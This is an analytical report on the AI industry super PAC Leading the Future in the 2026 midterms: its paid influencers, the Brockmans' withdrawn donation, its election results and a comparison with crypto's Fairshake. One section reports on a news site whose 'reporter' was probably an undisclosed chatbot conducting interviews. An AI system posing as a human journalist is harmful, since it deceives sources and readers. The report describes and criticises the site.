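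The missing name probably broke no federal election rule. Groups must identify themselves in ads that urge people to vote for or against a candidate, but the sample text mentioned no candidate or election. The Federal Trade Commission expects influencers to disclose when a company pays them to endorse its product. But the agency's guidance is for commercial advertising, and it is doubtful how far it covers a political message that promotes no particular product. If it applies, the "ad" label might be enough.

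The omission still misled viewers. People expect a television ad to make its sponsor's argument, but a mother telling her followers what she has "just learned" about China seems to be sharing her own view. Viewers might trust the message less if they knew it came from a group funded by the AI industry.

Undisclosed political sponsorship was common in 2026. NewsGuard approached TikTok influencers undercover, and 35% agreed to promote midterm candidates without disclosing payment (*Pay to Say*, 2026). California's campaign regulator investigated posts in which influencers did not disclose that Tom Steyer's campaign for governor had paid them, but it closed the case without fines (Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley, *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy*, 2026).

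Build American AI may also have paid influencers on the right. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November, identified at least two dozen AI-related campaigns on X through tracking links that the marketing firm Urban Legend apparently used. More than 80 influencers had probably received money for these posts, and most did not disclose it. One post labelled as an ad named Build American AI, which is good evidence linking the group to that post but not to the others. Some of the campaigns attacked OpenAI as "woke", which the network's donors are unlikely to have wanted. Urban Legend declined to comment.

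### The AI-written news site

In April 2026, a reporter calling himself Michael Chen emailed Nathan Calvin of Encode AI for comment on a Tennessee AI bill. Chen offered only a written interview. Calvin forwarded the email to Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI safety nonprofit The Midas Project.

*The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (Johnston, 2026) found no journalist with Chen's name connected to The Wire by Acutus, Chen's supposed employer. The site called its work independent journalism but named no editors and put no bylines on its articles. An AI detector classified 69% of its 94 articles as fully AI-generated and another 28% as partly so. Detectors make mistakes, but the site's public code was stronger evidence. It included a "Generate Story Draft" button and instructions for an "AI interviewer", so Chen was probably a chatbot.

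The evidence connecting the site to Leading the Future is much weaker. Only four posts on X linked to the site, and Patrick Hynes, president of the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them. The site had also quoted Hynes in an article, and its coverage often matched the interests of Novus's clients, which included Targeted Victory, Moffatt's consulting firm.

Johnston suspected that Leading the Future was funding the site, but qualified the claim with "if I'm right". Only about 15% of the articles covered AI. Others favoured drug companies, the crypto industry and Republican Senate candidates, which would make sense if Novus ran the site for several clients. Even if Novus did so, Targeted Victory might not have paid for the AI articles, or might have paid for them on behalf of a client other than Leading the Future.

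Futurism's *Pressing Matter* called the connection "not a smoking gun". But the Tech Oversight Project wrote that Johnston's organisation had exposed Leading the Future as "behind a fake news site", a claim that goes well beyond what Johnston found. Leading the Future and OpenAI distanced themselves from the site, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026). A contract or payment record could show who funded the articles, but none is public.

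## OpenAI's staff and the withdrawn $25 million

In June 2026 Greg Brockman told OpenAI's employees that he and his wife Anna had "no plans to donate more at this time" to Leading the Future. The network had expected another $25 million from them. The message became public at the end of September, five weeks before the election.

### The payment that never arrived

Leading the Future had said the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. The first half arrived in September 2025. In February 2026 the network told the New York Times that the second half would come by the end of March, according to Stan. Andreessen and Horowitz made their own second donation that month, but the Brockmans' payment did not appear in either of the next two quarterly reports.

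Anyone who remembered the February statement could have noticed the gap in April, when the network filed its first-quarter accounts. But an overdue payment and a cancelled one look the same in an FEC report, and neither the network nor the Brockmans announced any change. Politicians weighing the network's threats that summer may still have assumed that the withdrawn $25 million was coming.

### The objections inside OpenAI

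OpenAI employees criticised the donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block AI regulation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Stan. Brockman replied that he had given the money in a personal capacity.

The network had made that distinction harder to believe. In its launch announcement, quoted in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026), it claimed to represent "a coalition of leading AI companies and innovators". In May 2026 the head of its nonprofit named OpenAI as a funder, which the network denied. The same month, OpenAI employees questioned Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, about its relationship with the group, which he had helped to plan.

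On 1 June, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave employees a preview of a public statement, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026). "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views," OpenAI wrote. It added that it had no employee-funded PAC and had given nothing to candidates.

OpenAI also wrote that groups advocating on AI should be honest about whom they represent and avoid astroturfing (passing off a paid campaign as spontaneous public support). It did not accuse Leading the Future of this, but readers could easily guess which group OpenAI meant, because WIRED had revealed the network's paid influencers a month earlier and Transformer had already questioned its "grassroots" movement.

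The statement contained no criticism of Brockman's donation and no request that he stop giving. About ten days later, Brockman wrote on the company's Slack that he felt "terrible" that the network kept reflecting on OpenAI and had "become so much of a distraction for people here". He added that the couple had given $25 million and did not plan to give more.

The New York Times obtained the message and published its story on 30 September. Representatives of the Brockmans and of Leading the Future declined to comment. Two days later Semafor published Lovely's article, based on internal Slack messages.

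### Whether the staff changed Brockman's mind

Lovely's headline credits the employees with forcing Brockman to back down. The Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC that opposes the network, credited pressure from both inside and outside OpenAI, but it is not neutral, since it wants other donors to expect the same treatment. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) also linked the decision to "intense backlash".

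The best evidence is Brockman's message to the people who had complained, in which he apologised for the trouble the network had caused them and said he had no plans to give more. He had no obvious reason to raise the subject with staff unless their complaints mattered to him. He might still have exaggerated their influence, because telling colleagues he had listened would help restore good relations.

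The timing of the missed payment suggests a cause besides staff protest. The money was due by 31 March, and the earliest staff protest with a known date is the May meeting with Lehane. Unless employees had already complained in private, something else delayed the payment in the spring.

Brockman may also have had doubts. In a May interview, he said he did not agree with all of the network's spending decisions, the Journal reported. By then the network was running ads against Alex Bores over deportations, a subject far from the technological progress Brockman had said he wanted to support. It is not known whether he objected to those ads. Donors to large campaigns often disagree with some decisions, but few cancel $25 million for that reason.

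These explanations are compatible. A donor with doubts about how a group spends his money can delay a payment without much embarrassment, and complaints from colleagues can give him a reason not to make it at all. The staff probably turned a delay into a refusal, but Brockman might not have paid even if they had kept quiet.

Some of the other pressure came too late to explain Brockman's decision. Bores lost his primary on 23 June, about 12 days after the message, and the commentary on the result came after that. The employees' best-known donation to the other side also came after the primary.

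### Employees' donations and the boycott

In July, some OpenAI employees jointly pledged over $200,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, according to a Quartz report cited by Stan. This was less than 1% of the money Brockman had withheld, but it was useful to the alliance, which had planned a budget of $5 million. By mid-October, the alliance had spent $1.2 million opposing candidates supported by Leading the Future and had just announced another $1.65 million in donations, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

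Brad Carson of Public First had said that OpenAI staff also gave to its network, so people at the company may have paid for ads on both sides of Bores's primary.

The donations do not show what most of OpenAI's employees thought. A few dozen well-paid engineers could easily raise $200,000, and colleagues who agreed with Brockman had no need to say so. But employees rarely organise publicly against a political project funded by their company's president, and OpenAI would have found it hard to replace those who did.

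Outside pressure came mainly from QuitGPT, a campaign that asked people to stop using ChatGPT. By mid-June it claimed 700,000 pledges to cancel, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). Its organisers have since written that the boycott inspired "millions of people" to delete the app. Neither figure measures lost revenue, because people can sign a pledge and keep their accounts, and those who left may have been using the free version.

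The boycott also had more than one cause. Everything-PR's article is mostly about the Brockmans' other $25 million, which went to President Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc., and made Greg Brockman its largest donor of 2025. Stopping payments to Leading the Future would not have satisfied people who had cancelled over Trump. The organisers still made the network their main target, writing that there was "no higher priority than making LTF toxic".

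### OpenAI's position and Altman's remark

OpenAI supported a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, but its public position was very different by September 2026. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety rules based on what a model can do and promised that OpenAI would keep supporting state safety bills until Congress acted.

Leading the Future also wanted national rules and had endorsed New York's rewritten RAISE Act, so its position overlapped with OpenAI's. But OpenAI was now asking for binding requirements and encouraging states to legislate in the meantime, while the network complained about a "patchwork" of state laws and had never specified what a national standard should require. Lehane had advised on the network's creation a year earlier, so either his views had changed or he had concluded that being associated with the old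 ones would now do OpenAI too much harm.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further in an interview that Politico published on 4 October (Forster, 2026, *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation*). He said that the AI industry's political spending was clearly not working. *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026) presented this as an admission of failure at the polls.

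Altman made a narrower point about public opinion. In InoSMI's *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026), a Russian translation of the interview, he said he understood why people disliked AI and doubted that political spending would make them like it more. He wanted the industry to deal with the problems that worried people, and thought many of its members had failed to understand the situation.

That is a reasonable criticism of Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, which spent heavily on ads promoting AI and a national standard. It applies less to the super PACs, whose ads often didn't mention AI and could win votes without making anyone like AI more. Altman's remark is therefore poor evidence about whether the network's ads won votes.

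The interview came four days after the Times revealed Brockman's decision and about a week after Trump and technology executives signed an agreement on AI safety. Altman supported the agreement and said he would welcome more. In the interview, he also distanced OpenAI from the Silicon Valley investors funding campaigns against strict rules, including through Leading the Future. He told those who wanted to develop AI as fast as possible to be a little more careful about losing control of it.

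Altman said, however, that OpenAI favoured lighter regulation than Anthropic and was more willing to accept some fraud and misuse in return for the technology's benefits. On those questions he was probably still closer to the network's donors than to Public First. He objected to the donors' campaign partly because it had failed to win people over.

### Ron Conway and the other donors

A week after Altman's interview appeared, Jay Carney told Politico that Ron Conway, the network's best-known Democratic donor, regretted ever giving it money, Hashim and Irwin reported. Carney, who was President Obama's press secretary, runs policy and communications at Conway's investment firm, SV Angel (Clarke, 2026, *Elites Influencing Democrats on AI Policy*).

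Conway had given his $500,000 to Think Big a year earlier, so his regret didn't reduce its funds, but it did damage the network's claim to have support from both parties. He had also broken with the crypto network Fairshake in 2024, after it announced support for Senator Sherrod Brown's Republican opponent (Gerut, 2024, *Tech billionaire Ron Conway blindsided by crypto allies*). Hashim thought Leading the Future had repeated Fairshake's mistake of recruiting donors from both parties and then alienating some of them with partisan spending. That may explain Conway's change of heart, but it doesn't fit Brockman, who had given as much to Trump's super PAC as to Leading the Future.

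By late October the network was "hemorrhaging donors", according to *Losing donors and under fire, AI industry super PAC retreats* (2026), which Cedar News carried without naming the original publisher. An anonymous Democratic fundraiser from Silicon Valley said of the network's leaders, "They're trying to hide right now."

The super PACs' accounts only partly support this. They list seven donors, three of whom, the Brockmans and Conway, are known to have stopped giving or regretted it. Those three gave about a third of the money. Nothing suggests that Lonsdale or Perplexity had second thoughts, although neither gave again. The fundraiser may have meant people who had privately promised money, or donors to the nonprofit, whose names are not public.

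Perhaps more worrying for the network, its most committed donors had also stopped giving. Andreessen and Horowitz gave nothing to the super PACs between their February donation and the last reports before the election, and Leading the Future received no donations in the third quarter, according to Hashim and Irwin. Andreessen and Horowitz may have seen no need to give more while the network had plenty of cash. Hashim expected the remaining donors to regroup and return in 2028 with a more partisan plan.

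The network declined to comment on the Brockmans and did not reply when Sledge asked about its finances and spending in late October, according to Bot Mutiny.

### What is left of the $125 million

If the $125 million that the network announced in January included the Brockmans' second payment, the real total was $100 million. The network has never published a list of the commitments it counted, so the $125 million may not have included that payment. In June, News Times (2026) carried a report that the network had $25 million from the Brockmans and $100 million tied to a large venture capital firm with a stake in OpenAI, evidently Andreessen Horowitz. Those figures add up to $125 million without a second payment from the Brockmans.

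| | Second payment included | Second payment not included |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen and Horowitz | $50 million | $100 million |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | $50 million | $25 million |
| Other or unidentified sources | $25 million | Almost nothing |
| Total announced in January | $125 million | $125 million |
| Total without the second payment | $100 million | $125 million |

The second column is right only if Andreessen Horowitz gave or pledged another $50 million that does not appear in the super PACs' accounts. That money could have gone to Build American AI, which had about that much in cash by the end of August, or it could be another unpaid pledge. The first column seems more likely to be right, because the network said it was counting commitments and, within weeks of announcing the total, told the Times to expect the Brockmans' money by the end of March.

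In either case, the super PACs had received $75.85 million by mid-October, or 61% of the announced total. The Brockmans' second payment would have raised that to 81% and brought their own contributions to $50 million, matching the $50 million from Andreessen and Horowitz.

The missing payment probably did not force the network to cancel any ads. Its super PACs' last reports before the election showed that they still had $34 million, more than the Brockmans had withheld.

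## The general election of November 2026

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on candidates in safe seats. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites WIRED for that figure. The network spent $37.6 million on ads for and against candidates over the whole cycle, so nearly three-quarters of that went to primaries. Its only large expenditure on a close race in November was about $5 million for a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost.

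### The move to safe seats

Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, based on FEC records and independent ratings of how close each race was. In the primaries, most of the money had gone to races whose outcome was in doubt.

The 5% figure makes the network look slightly more cautious than it was. It covers Public First as well as Leading the Future, and is a share of all their spending, including $50.7 million in primaries. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general-election races by 26 October. Even if all of that had gone to close races, it would have been at most 13% of the two networks' total.

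The count also stopped a week before the vote. Building the Future, the network's new super PAC for supporters of data centres, spent $2.5 million on the South Carolina race from mid-October, almost 7% of the network's direct spending for the cycle.

Much of the rest supported candidates who were likely to win without it. Transformer lists $638,000 from Think Big, the network's Democratic super PAC, for Robert Menendez of New Jersey, $599,000 for Jimmy Panetta of California and $288,000 for Marilyn Strickland of Washington. All three are incumbents in seats that Democrats rarely lose. These totals may include primary ads.

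### Why the network avoided close races

The observers Sledge interviewed thought the super PACs had realised how unpopular AI had become. An opponent can attack a candidate for having the industry's support, which would do the most harm in a close race. But the network's ads often did not mention AI, so it could spend money without drawing much attention to the subject. And in October it spent most heavily in a state where the Democrat was already campaigning against data centres.

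The network may also have been saving money. It had received no large donation since February, and the Brockmans' second $25 million was not coming. Unspent money could still influence legislators in 2027, when a new Congress would consider AI bills. This would explain why the network spent little, but not why it spent that money on safe seats.

A third possibility is that the network had already got most of what it wanted. Most of its candidates had won their primaries, many of them in safe seats. It could then spend small sums on safe incumbents to reward allies and get a hearing from people who would definitely be in Congress. Fairshake had done the same in 2024 without facing comparable public hostility.

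The network wants votes from both parties, and spending in close general elections also risks a partisan backlash like the one Fairshake met in Ohio. Its aims therefore probably explain most of its caution, and the hostility to data centres gave it another reason to stay out of these races.

### The South Carolina Senate race

*Does Annie Andrews have a shot at U.S. Senate seat?* (O'Toole, 2026) reports that Republicans had beaten every Democrat who ran statewide in South Carolina for 20 years. Darline Graham had recently become a senator when she entered a special Republican primary on 11 August. American Mission, the network's Republican super PAC, supported her through the runoff. At that stage, its campaign for her was much like the network's other primary campaigns, because the Republican nominee could expect to win in November.

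The Democratic nominee, Annie Andrews, a doctor, made data centres a central issue. In September her campaign launched a website called *Data Center Darline* (2026), which quoted Graham saying "We have to have data centers" and "I just said I'm for data centers." It accused Graham of supporting nearly $70 billion in tax breaks for data centres. It also described a $2.8 billion project in Spartanburg, where residents had gone to court, saying they had been denied a proper public review.

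The website then linked Graham's position to the network's money, saying that a "pro-AI super PAC" had spent over $1.1 million on her. It named Greg Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz as the PAC's donors and called Graham their "puppet". Campaign Legal Center and others had spent months explaining where the network's money came from, and Andrews presented the same information to voters worried about their electricity bills.

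Andrews also called for a two-year moratorium on new data centres so that local officials could negotiate with developers, and promised, "If a community says no, the answer is no." Graham wanted more data centres and argued that they helped the United States compete in technology, according to WSOC TV's *Data center debate continues following Andrews’ victory in South Carolina* (2026).

Building the Future began advertising for Graham several weeks after the website appeared, and spent its entire $2.5 million on her race. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) described the spending as a sign of an industry "desperate to maintain allies" as the public turned against it. The network may have reasoned that voters already associated Graham with data centres, so more help could do little damage. Abandoning her would also have shown other politicians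 that the network might desert them if data centres became unpopular in their states.

Published totals for the network's support of Graham differ by more than $1 million.

| Source | Date | AI money supporting Graham |
|---|---|---|
| Rouhandeh | 30 October | $4.5 million |
| White | 4 November | Nearly $4.1 million |
| Sataua | 4 November | $4,801,981 |
| Citation Needed's tracker | December | $5.2 million |

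Sataua took the $4.8 million from the same tracker that showed $5.2 million a month later, so late filings probably explain the increase. The lowest figure comes from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) by White, who runs the tracker, and perhaps rests on data that did not yet include all the final weeks' ads. Subtracting Building the Future's $2.5 million from the December total, which is the most complete, leaves about $2.7 million for American Mission.

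Andrews beat Graham by 51.1% to 46.7% in a state that Trump had carried by about 18 points in 2024. Graham, a Republican, had roughly $10 million in outside support from the network and a Republican super PAC. The super PAC put in $5 million, according to CBS News' *GOP super PAC pours $5 million* (2026).

The network's help may have hurt Graham. Andrews would have lost if about 2.2% of voters had switched to Graham, and the data-centre attacks may well have moved that many. But Andrews could have used Graham's own statements without the super PACs, and the money was only part of the attack. No public study compares voters who heard about Graham's donors with similar voters who did not.

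### The network's other close races

Three more of the network's candidates were in races that Sataua counted among the most competitive.

| Race | Candidate | Network's spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (R) | $5.2 million | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana 1st District | Aaron Flint (R) | $590,000 | Lost, about 45.7% to 51.5% |
| North Carolina 1st District | Laurie Buckhout (R) | $509,000, in the primary | Lost, about 46.8% to 50.1% |
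| Florida 25th District | Jared Moskowitz (D) | $310,000 | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |

The Montana and North Carolina percentages are from the morning after the election. Both Republicans had conceded by then. Sataua counted $260,000 for Moskowitz, while Transformer's tracker listed $310,000.

About 95% of the $6.6 million in the table supported candidates who lost, but most of that was for Graham, and the network spent little on the others. In North Carolina, White found that the network had helped Buckhout win the primary. The Guardrails Alliance then spent $612,000 against her in the general election, more than the network had spent for her.

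### Public First's results

Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", Stan reported. Public First's own candidates had mixed results in close races.

| Race | Public First's side | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama 2nd District | For Rhett Marques (R) | $960,000, in the primary | Lost |
| Florida 25th District | For Scott Singer (R) | $857,000 | Lost |
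| Colorado 8th District | Against Gabe Evans (R) | $600,000 | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | For Pete Ricketts (R) | About $270,000 | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

The two networks spent on opposite sides in Florida's 25th District, where Leading the Future's candidate, Moskowitz, won even though Public First spent nearly three times as much. The result is only weak evidence that Leading the Future's support was more valuable, because Moskowitz was an incumbent Democrat in a good year for Democrats and might have won if neither network had spent anything.

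### Three ways of counting

Sataua's Fortune article listed the closest races involving either network, and Stan noted that most of the Republicans on that list lost. WIRED's $10 million figure covers only Leading the Future's general-election spending and excludes the primaries, where the network did best.

White found that crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. White's *Election results* counts a race as competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or only leaning towards one party. Moskowitz's race is not among the 12, although Sataua included it.

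White's tally is a poor measure of Leading the Future's own performance, because only one of the nine losses, South Carolina, was Leading the Future's. Of the money spent on losing races, more than $64 million came from crypto groups in the Ohio Senate race alone. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group that belongs to neither network, supported losing Senate candidates in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas. White listed Buckhout's race separately as a mixed result, and Flint's race was still undecided at the time.

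On the same morning, White predicted "a very different story out of the industry", one based on its overall win rate. In promising "a multi-cycle effort", Leading the Future did not dispute the November losses. It could have claimed a high win rate. The network spent money in 50 races, and four of its candidates are known to have lost: the three Republicans above and Jesse Jackson Jr. in the Illinois primary. If all the others won, and the defeat of Alex Bores in New York counts as a success, the network got the result it wanted in 46 races, or 92%.

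That rate would be almost the same as Fairshake's in 2024 and just as uninformative. The network's record in contested primaries is much better evidence in its favour. All of its known candidates in races that meet White's stricter definition of competitive lost in November.

### A bad year for Republicans

Democrats won control of Congress. They took Senate seats in Ohio, Texas, Iowa, Kansas and Maine, and the governorships of Texas and Ohio. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argued that opposition to data centres helped shape key races.

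Party alone predicts the results in both tables. Democrats won every race against a Republican, regardless of which AI network had spent money or on which side. The only Republican winner, Ricketts, faced an independent. Moskowitz's five-point win suggests that AI money did not in itself hurt candidates.

In Kansas, which Trump had carried by about 16 points, Republican senator Roger Marshall lost to a Democrat. White counted only $81,000 of AI money supporting Marshall. A Republican could evidently lose a safe state that year with very little help from the AI industry, so the network's $5.2 million need not explain Graham's defeat in South Carolina.

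Large donors with other interests also did badly. *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Elon Musk's preferred candidate lost in Texas and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races. These losses suggest that money, whatever its source, did little to protect candidates from the swing to the Democrats.

South Carolina may have been unusual. The Republican margin in Florida fell by about 12 points between Trump's win in 2024 and Byron Donalds's win for governor, compared with a fall of about 22 points in South Carolina. Data centres could explain some of the difference, but so could the two candidates, and data centres were an issue in Florida as well. Measuring an AI effect would require comparing many Republicans the network supported with many similar ones it didn't. The network supported too few in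 close races for that comparison to be very informative.

### The data-centre ballot measures

Opponents of development won 40 of November's 41 local ballot measures on data centres. These votes are much clearer evidence of public opinion than the candidates' results, because no candidate's personality or party affected them and such a lopsided result would be very unlikely if the public were evenly divided.

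Data centres usually reach the ballot where a company wants to build one and residents have organised to stop it, so the 41 places were not a random sample of the country. A town that welcomes a data centre has little reason to hold a vote. The measures therefore show strong opposition in the places most affected, but not how common it is elsewhere.

They also concerned data centre construction, not the laws that Leading the Future was founded to override. A voter might reject a data centre because of its water use and have no opinion on whether Congress should replace New York's reporting rules for AI developers.

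The results were nevertheless bad news for Build American AI, which had begun promoting data centres only at the end of August. *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026) reported that all $50 million of its cash was available for such campaigns. The nonprofit would have needed to reverse a strong trend in public opinion within two months.

### What the network spent and what it had left

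Published figures for the network's money seem to contradict each other. Citation Needed lists $80.8 million raised, $37.6 million spent and $0 remaining, while WIRED reported that the network ended the cycle with just over $20 million.

Removing the tracker's double counting reduces the $80.8 million to $75.85 million in donations. The $37.6 million covers only independent expenditures, so it excludes spending on polling, legal fees, staff and gifts to other organisations.

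| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Donations to the super PACs | $75.85 million |
| Independent expenditures | $37.6 million |
| Transfer to the Florida committee supporting Donalds | $3 million |
| Donation to Build American AI | $0.5 million |
| Cash left after the election, according to WIRED | Just over $20 million |
| Other costs, by subtraction | Between $14 million and $15 million |

Think Big's accounts explain part of the last line. It had spent $23.09 million by 14 October, but only $18.79 million on independent expenditures even by 1 December, according to Transformer. At least $4.3 million must have gone on other things, such as the polls and consultants it paid for through its Delaware company. American Mission had paid its Delaware company about $1.1 million more than it spent on independent expenditures.

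That leaves roughly $9 million unaccounted for. The network could have spent it on overhead, or given it to state committees or its nonprofit in the last weeks of the campaign. Or WIRED's figure may be too low. The super PACs' post-election reports should show which of these explains the gap.

A figure of $55.7 million for the network's spending has also circulated, without a clear source. It almost exactly equals the $75.85 million in donations minus $20.15 million in cash, so it is probably an estimate of everything the network spent. The $37.6 million includes only its direct spending on races.

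The tracker's $0 balance is almost certainly wrong. The super PACs reported having $34 million in their last filings before the election. They would have had to spend all of it within weeks, and the ads they reported cost far less.

The $0 also does not follow from the tracker's other numbers. In July, Citation Needed's *Networks* showed $51.2 million remaining, which was the money raised minus independent expenditures. The same calculation would have given about $43 million in December. The site's *Frequently asked questions* warns that its figures may not add up, because committees report their ads sooner than their donations. The zero may be a missing value or come from Building the Future, whose only available report showed no cash.

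The network therefore has some money for the "multi-cycle effort" it promised. Just over $20 million would pay for two more campaigns as large as the one against Bores. Build American AI may also still have much of its $50 million. But the super PACs would need new donations to spend as much on the 2028 elections as they did in 2026.

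## AI and crypto spending compared

Leading the Future's super PACs began 2026 with $49.6 million in cash, about a quarter of the $193 million held by Fairshake, the crypto industry's network.

The table compares the two networks over the whole election cycle. Citation Needed's *FairShake* gives the crypto network's money and donors, and White gives its record in competitive races.

| | Leading the Future | Fairshake |
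|---|---|---|
| Cash on 1 January 2026 | $49.6 million | $193 million |
| Money raised | $75.85 million | $147.1 million |
| Money spent on races | $37.6 million | $154.5 million |
| Number of races | 50 | 89 |
| Share of spending in competitive general elections | At most 17% | About 47% |
| Record in competitive general elections | 0 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| Record in competitive primaries | 7 of 8, among its larger races | 9 of 14 |
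| Main sources of money | Andreessen and Horowitz 66%, the Brockmans 33% | Coinbase 44%, Ripple 33%, Andreessen and Horowitz 16% |

Leading the Future's 17% is a maximum because it includes money that two of its three candidates received during their primaries. Its primary record includes the defeat of Alex Bores as a success. Fairshake's primary record is based on White's count of 10 wins in 18 competitive races, excluding the four general elections.

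For such counts, Citation Needed's *Elections* uses the Cook Political Report's ratings from late October and does not update them. By then, months of advertising could have turned a close race into a safe one, so the network's most useful spending would look like spending on an easy win. Forecasters rarely rate primaries, so the two networks' primary records are only roughly comparable.

Both networks depend on very few donors, and Andreessen and Horowitz fund both. They gave Fairshake $24 million in December 2025, less than half of the $50 million they gave Leading the Future. Duong (2026), who tracks both industries' political spending, calls the networks "intertwined" and found them spending in some of the same races. The main difference is that Coinbase and Ripple gave to Fairshake as companies, while Leading the Future relied on wealthy individuals, who may be less steady donors if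 their colleagues object.

Fairshake also finished with more money than Leading the Future, which had just over $20 million left. Citation Needed's tracker shows Fairshake with $67.4 million left, but the actual figure is probably lower. Fairshake started with $193 million and spent about $151 million on races in 2026, which leaves a little over $40 million before overheads. The tracker lists no donations from Fairshake's three main backers after December 2025. It may have counted Coinbase's $23 million donation of December 2024 twice, as money carried over and as money raised.

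### The industries and other super PACs

The totals for each industry are larger than those for the two networks. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to tracker figures cited by Stan. Using the same tracker, *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) put the crypto industry's war chest at roughly $260 million. Reuters estimated crypto spending at about $200 million, rather than $170 million, in *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* (Lang and Price, 2026). The Reuters estimate may include contributions to candidates as well as super PACs' own spending.

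Fairshake accounted for about 91% of the crypto total, while Leading the Future accounted for only 48% of the AI total. Much of the other AI money came from Leading the Future's opponents.

AI groups also spent earlier. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that they had raised $107 million and spent $55.5 million on federal races by mid-August, so about 70% of their spending came before the autumn campaign. By White's figures, crypto groups spent more than half their money on general elections.

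Fairshake was large even compared with the parties' own super PACs. The Nation reported that Fairshake ended March with $170.4 million, slightly more than the Senate Leadership Fund, which helps elect Republican senators. Leading the Future's main committee had $51.1 million then. President Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc., had almost $300 million early in the year, about six times as much as Leading the Future. White also ranked Fairshake above United Democracy Project, the super PAC of the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC. However, Sledge reported that AIPAC had moved its spending out of public view, so its super PAC's accounts may understate its role.

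Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* attributes $294 million to crypto, AI, Big Tech and online betting companies, 57% of all the corporate spending on federal elections reported at that point in the cycle. A count of corporate money should leave out the Brockmans' $25 million, because they gave as individuals.

### Ohio, Nebraska and Illinois

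Fairshake spent the most in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown, the Democrat it had campaigned against in 2024, was trying to return to the Senate. It spent $36.9 million supporting the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, and $19.7 million attacking Brown. The combined $56.6 million was one and a half times what Leading the Future spent on all its races. Other crypto groups brought the industry's total in Ohio to $64 million, but Brown won.

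Lang and Price reported that strategists saw the race as a test of the industry's power because Senate Democrats had just blocked the Clarity Act, a bill to create a regulatory framework for digital assets. At the time of the September vote, Fairshake could still point to Brown's 2024 defeat and had tens of millions of dollars to spend, but fear of the network did not win over the Democrats it needed.

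In Nebraska, Fairshake spent $13.5 million opposing Dan Osborn, an independent who had spoken positively about crypto. It favored the Republican incumbent, Pete Ricketts, who sits on the Senate Banking Committee and voted for the Clarity Act. Ricketts won by more than six points. Fairshake's spokesman, Geoff Vetter, said the network was proud to have helped Ricketts "weather the waves of a hard-fought cycle". The ads may have helped, but to decide the race they would have had to move more than 3% of voters from Osborn to Ricketts.

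In the March primary in Illinois, Fairshake spent about $10 million attacking Juliana Stratton, the lieutenant governor, who was seeking the Democratic nomination for the Senate. Stratton won the primary and then the seat. Fortune reported that crypto and AI spending became "a lightning rod" in the state's primaries. Crypto groups also spent $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford in an Illinois House race and $2.1 million against Oliver Gilbert in a Florida one, and both candidates won.

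Brown and Stratton account for $29.7 million of the $35.7 million Fairshake spent opposing Democrats, so at least 83% of that money was spent unsuccessfully. These losses may matter more than the others because they weaken the threat the network relies on.

Fairshake did much better when it supported candidates in primaries. It spent $12.2 million on Barry Moore in Alabama's Republican Senate primary and $7.2 million on Andy Barr in Kentucky's, and both won. According to White, $30.8 million of the $48.5 million that all crypto super PACs spent in competitive primaries and runoffs went to the winning side.

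### Why the counts differ

Fairshake's spokesman told the newsletter *Crypto In America* that the network had supported the winner in 86 of 93 races. Several other counts have been reported.

| Source | What it counts | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Fairshake | All races | 86 of 93 (92%) |
| White, 13 November | All races | 84 of 92 (91%) |
| White, 13 November | Competitive races only | 10 of 18 (56%) |
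| Lang and Price, 4 November | Races called by then, and several not yet called | 29 of 34 (85%) |
| Lang and Price, 4 November | House candidates who received at least $1 million | 3 of 6 (50%) |

Lang and Price count 34 races, which equals the 32 House candidates they say Fairshake supported plus the Ohio and Nebraska Senate races. Their count therefore probably leaves out races that ended in a primary. The tracker lists 89 races, perhaps because it counts a primary and a general election for the same seat as one race.

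Small disagreements about the total hardly matter because easy wins by favourites keep the overall win rate high, as they did in 2024. About half of Fairshake's money supported the losing side.

### Public hostility and data centres

AI might be a harder cause for a super PAC than crypto because voters have stronger opinions about it. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) noted in February that voters increasingly feared AI would raise energy costs and take jobs.

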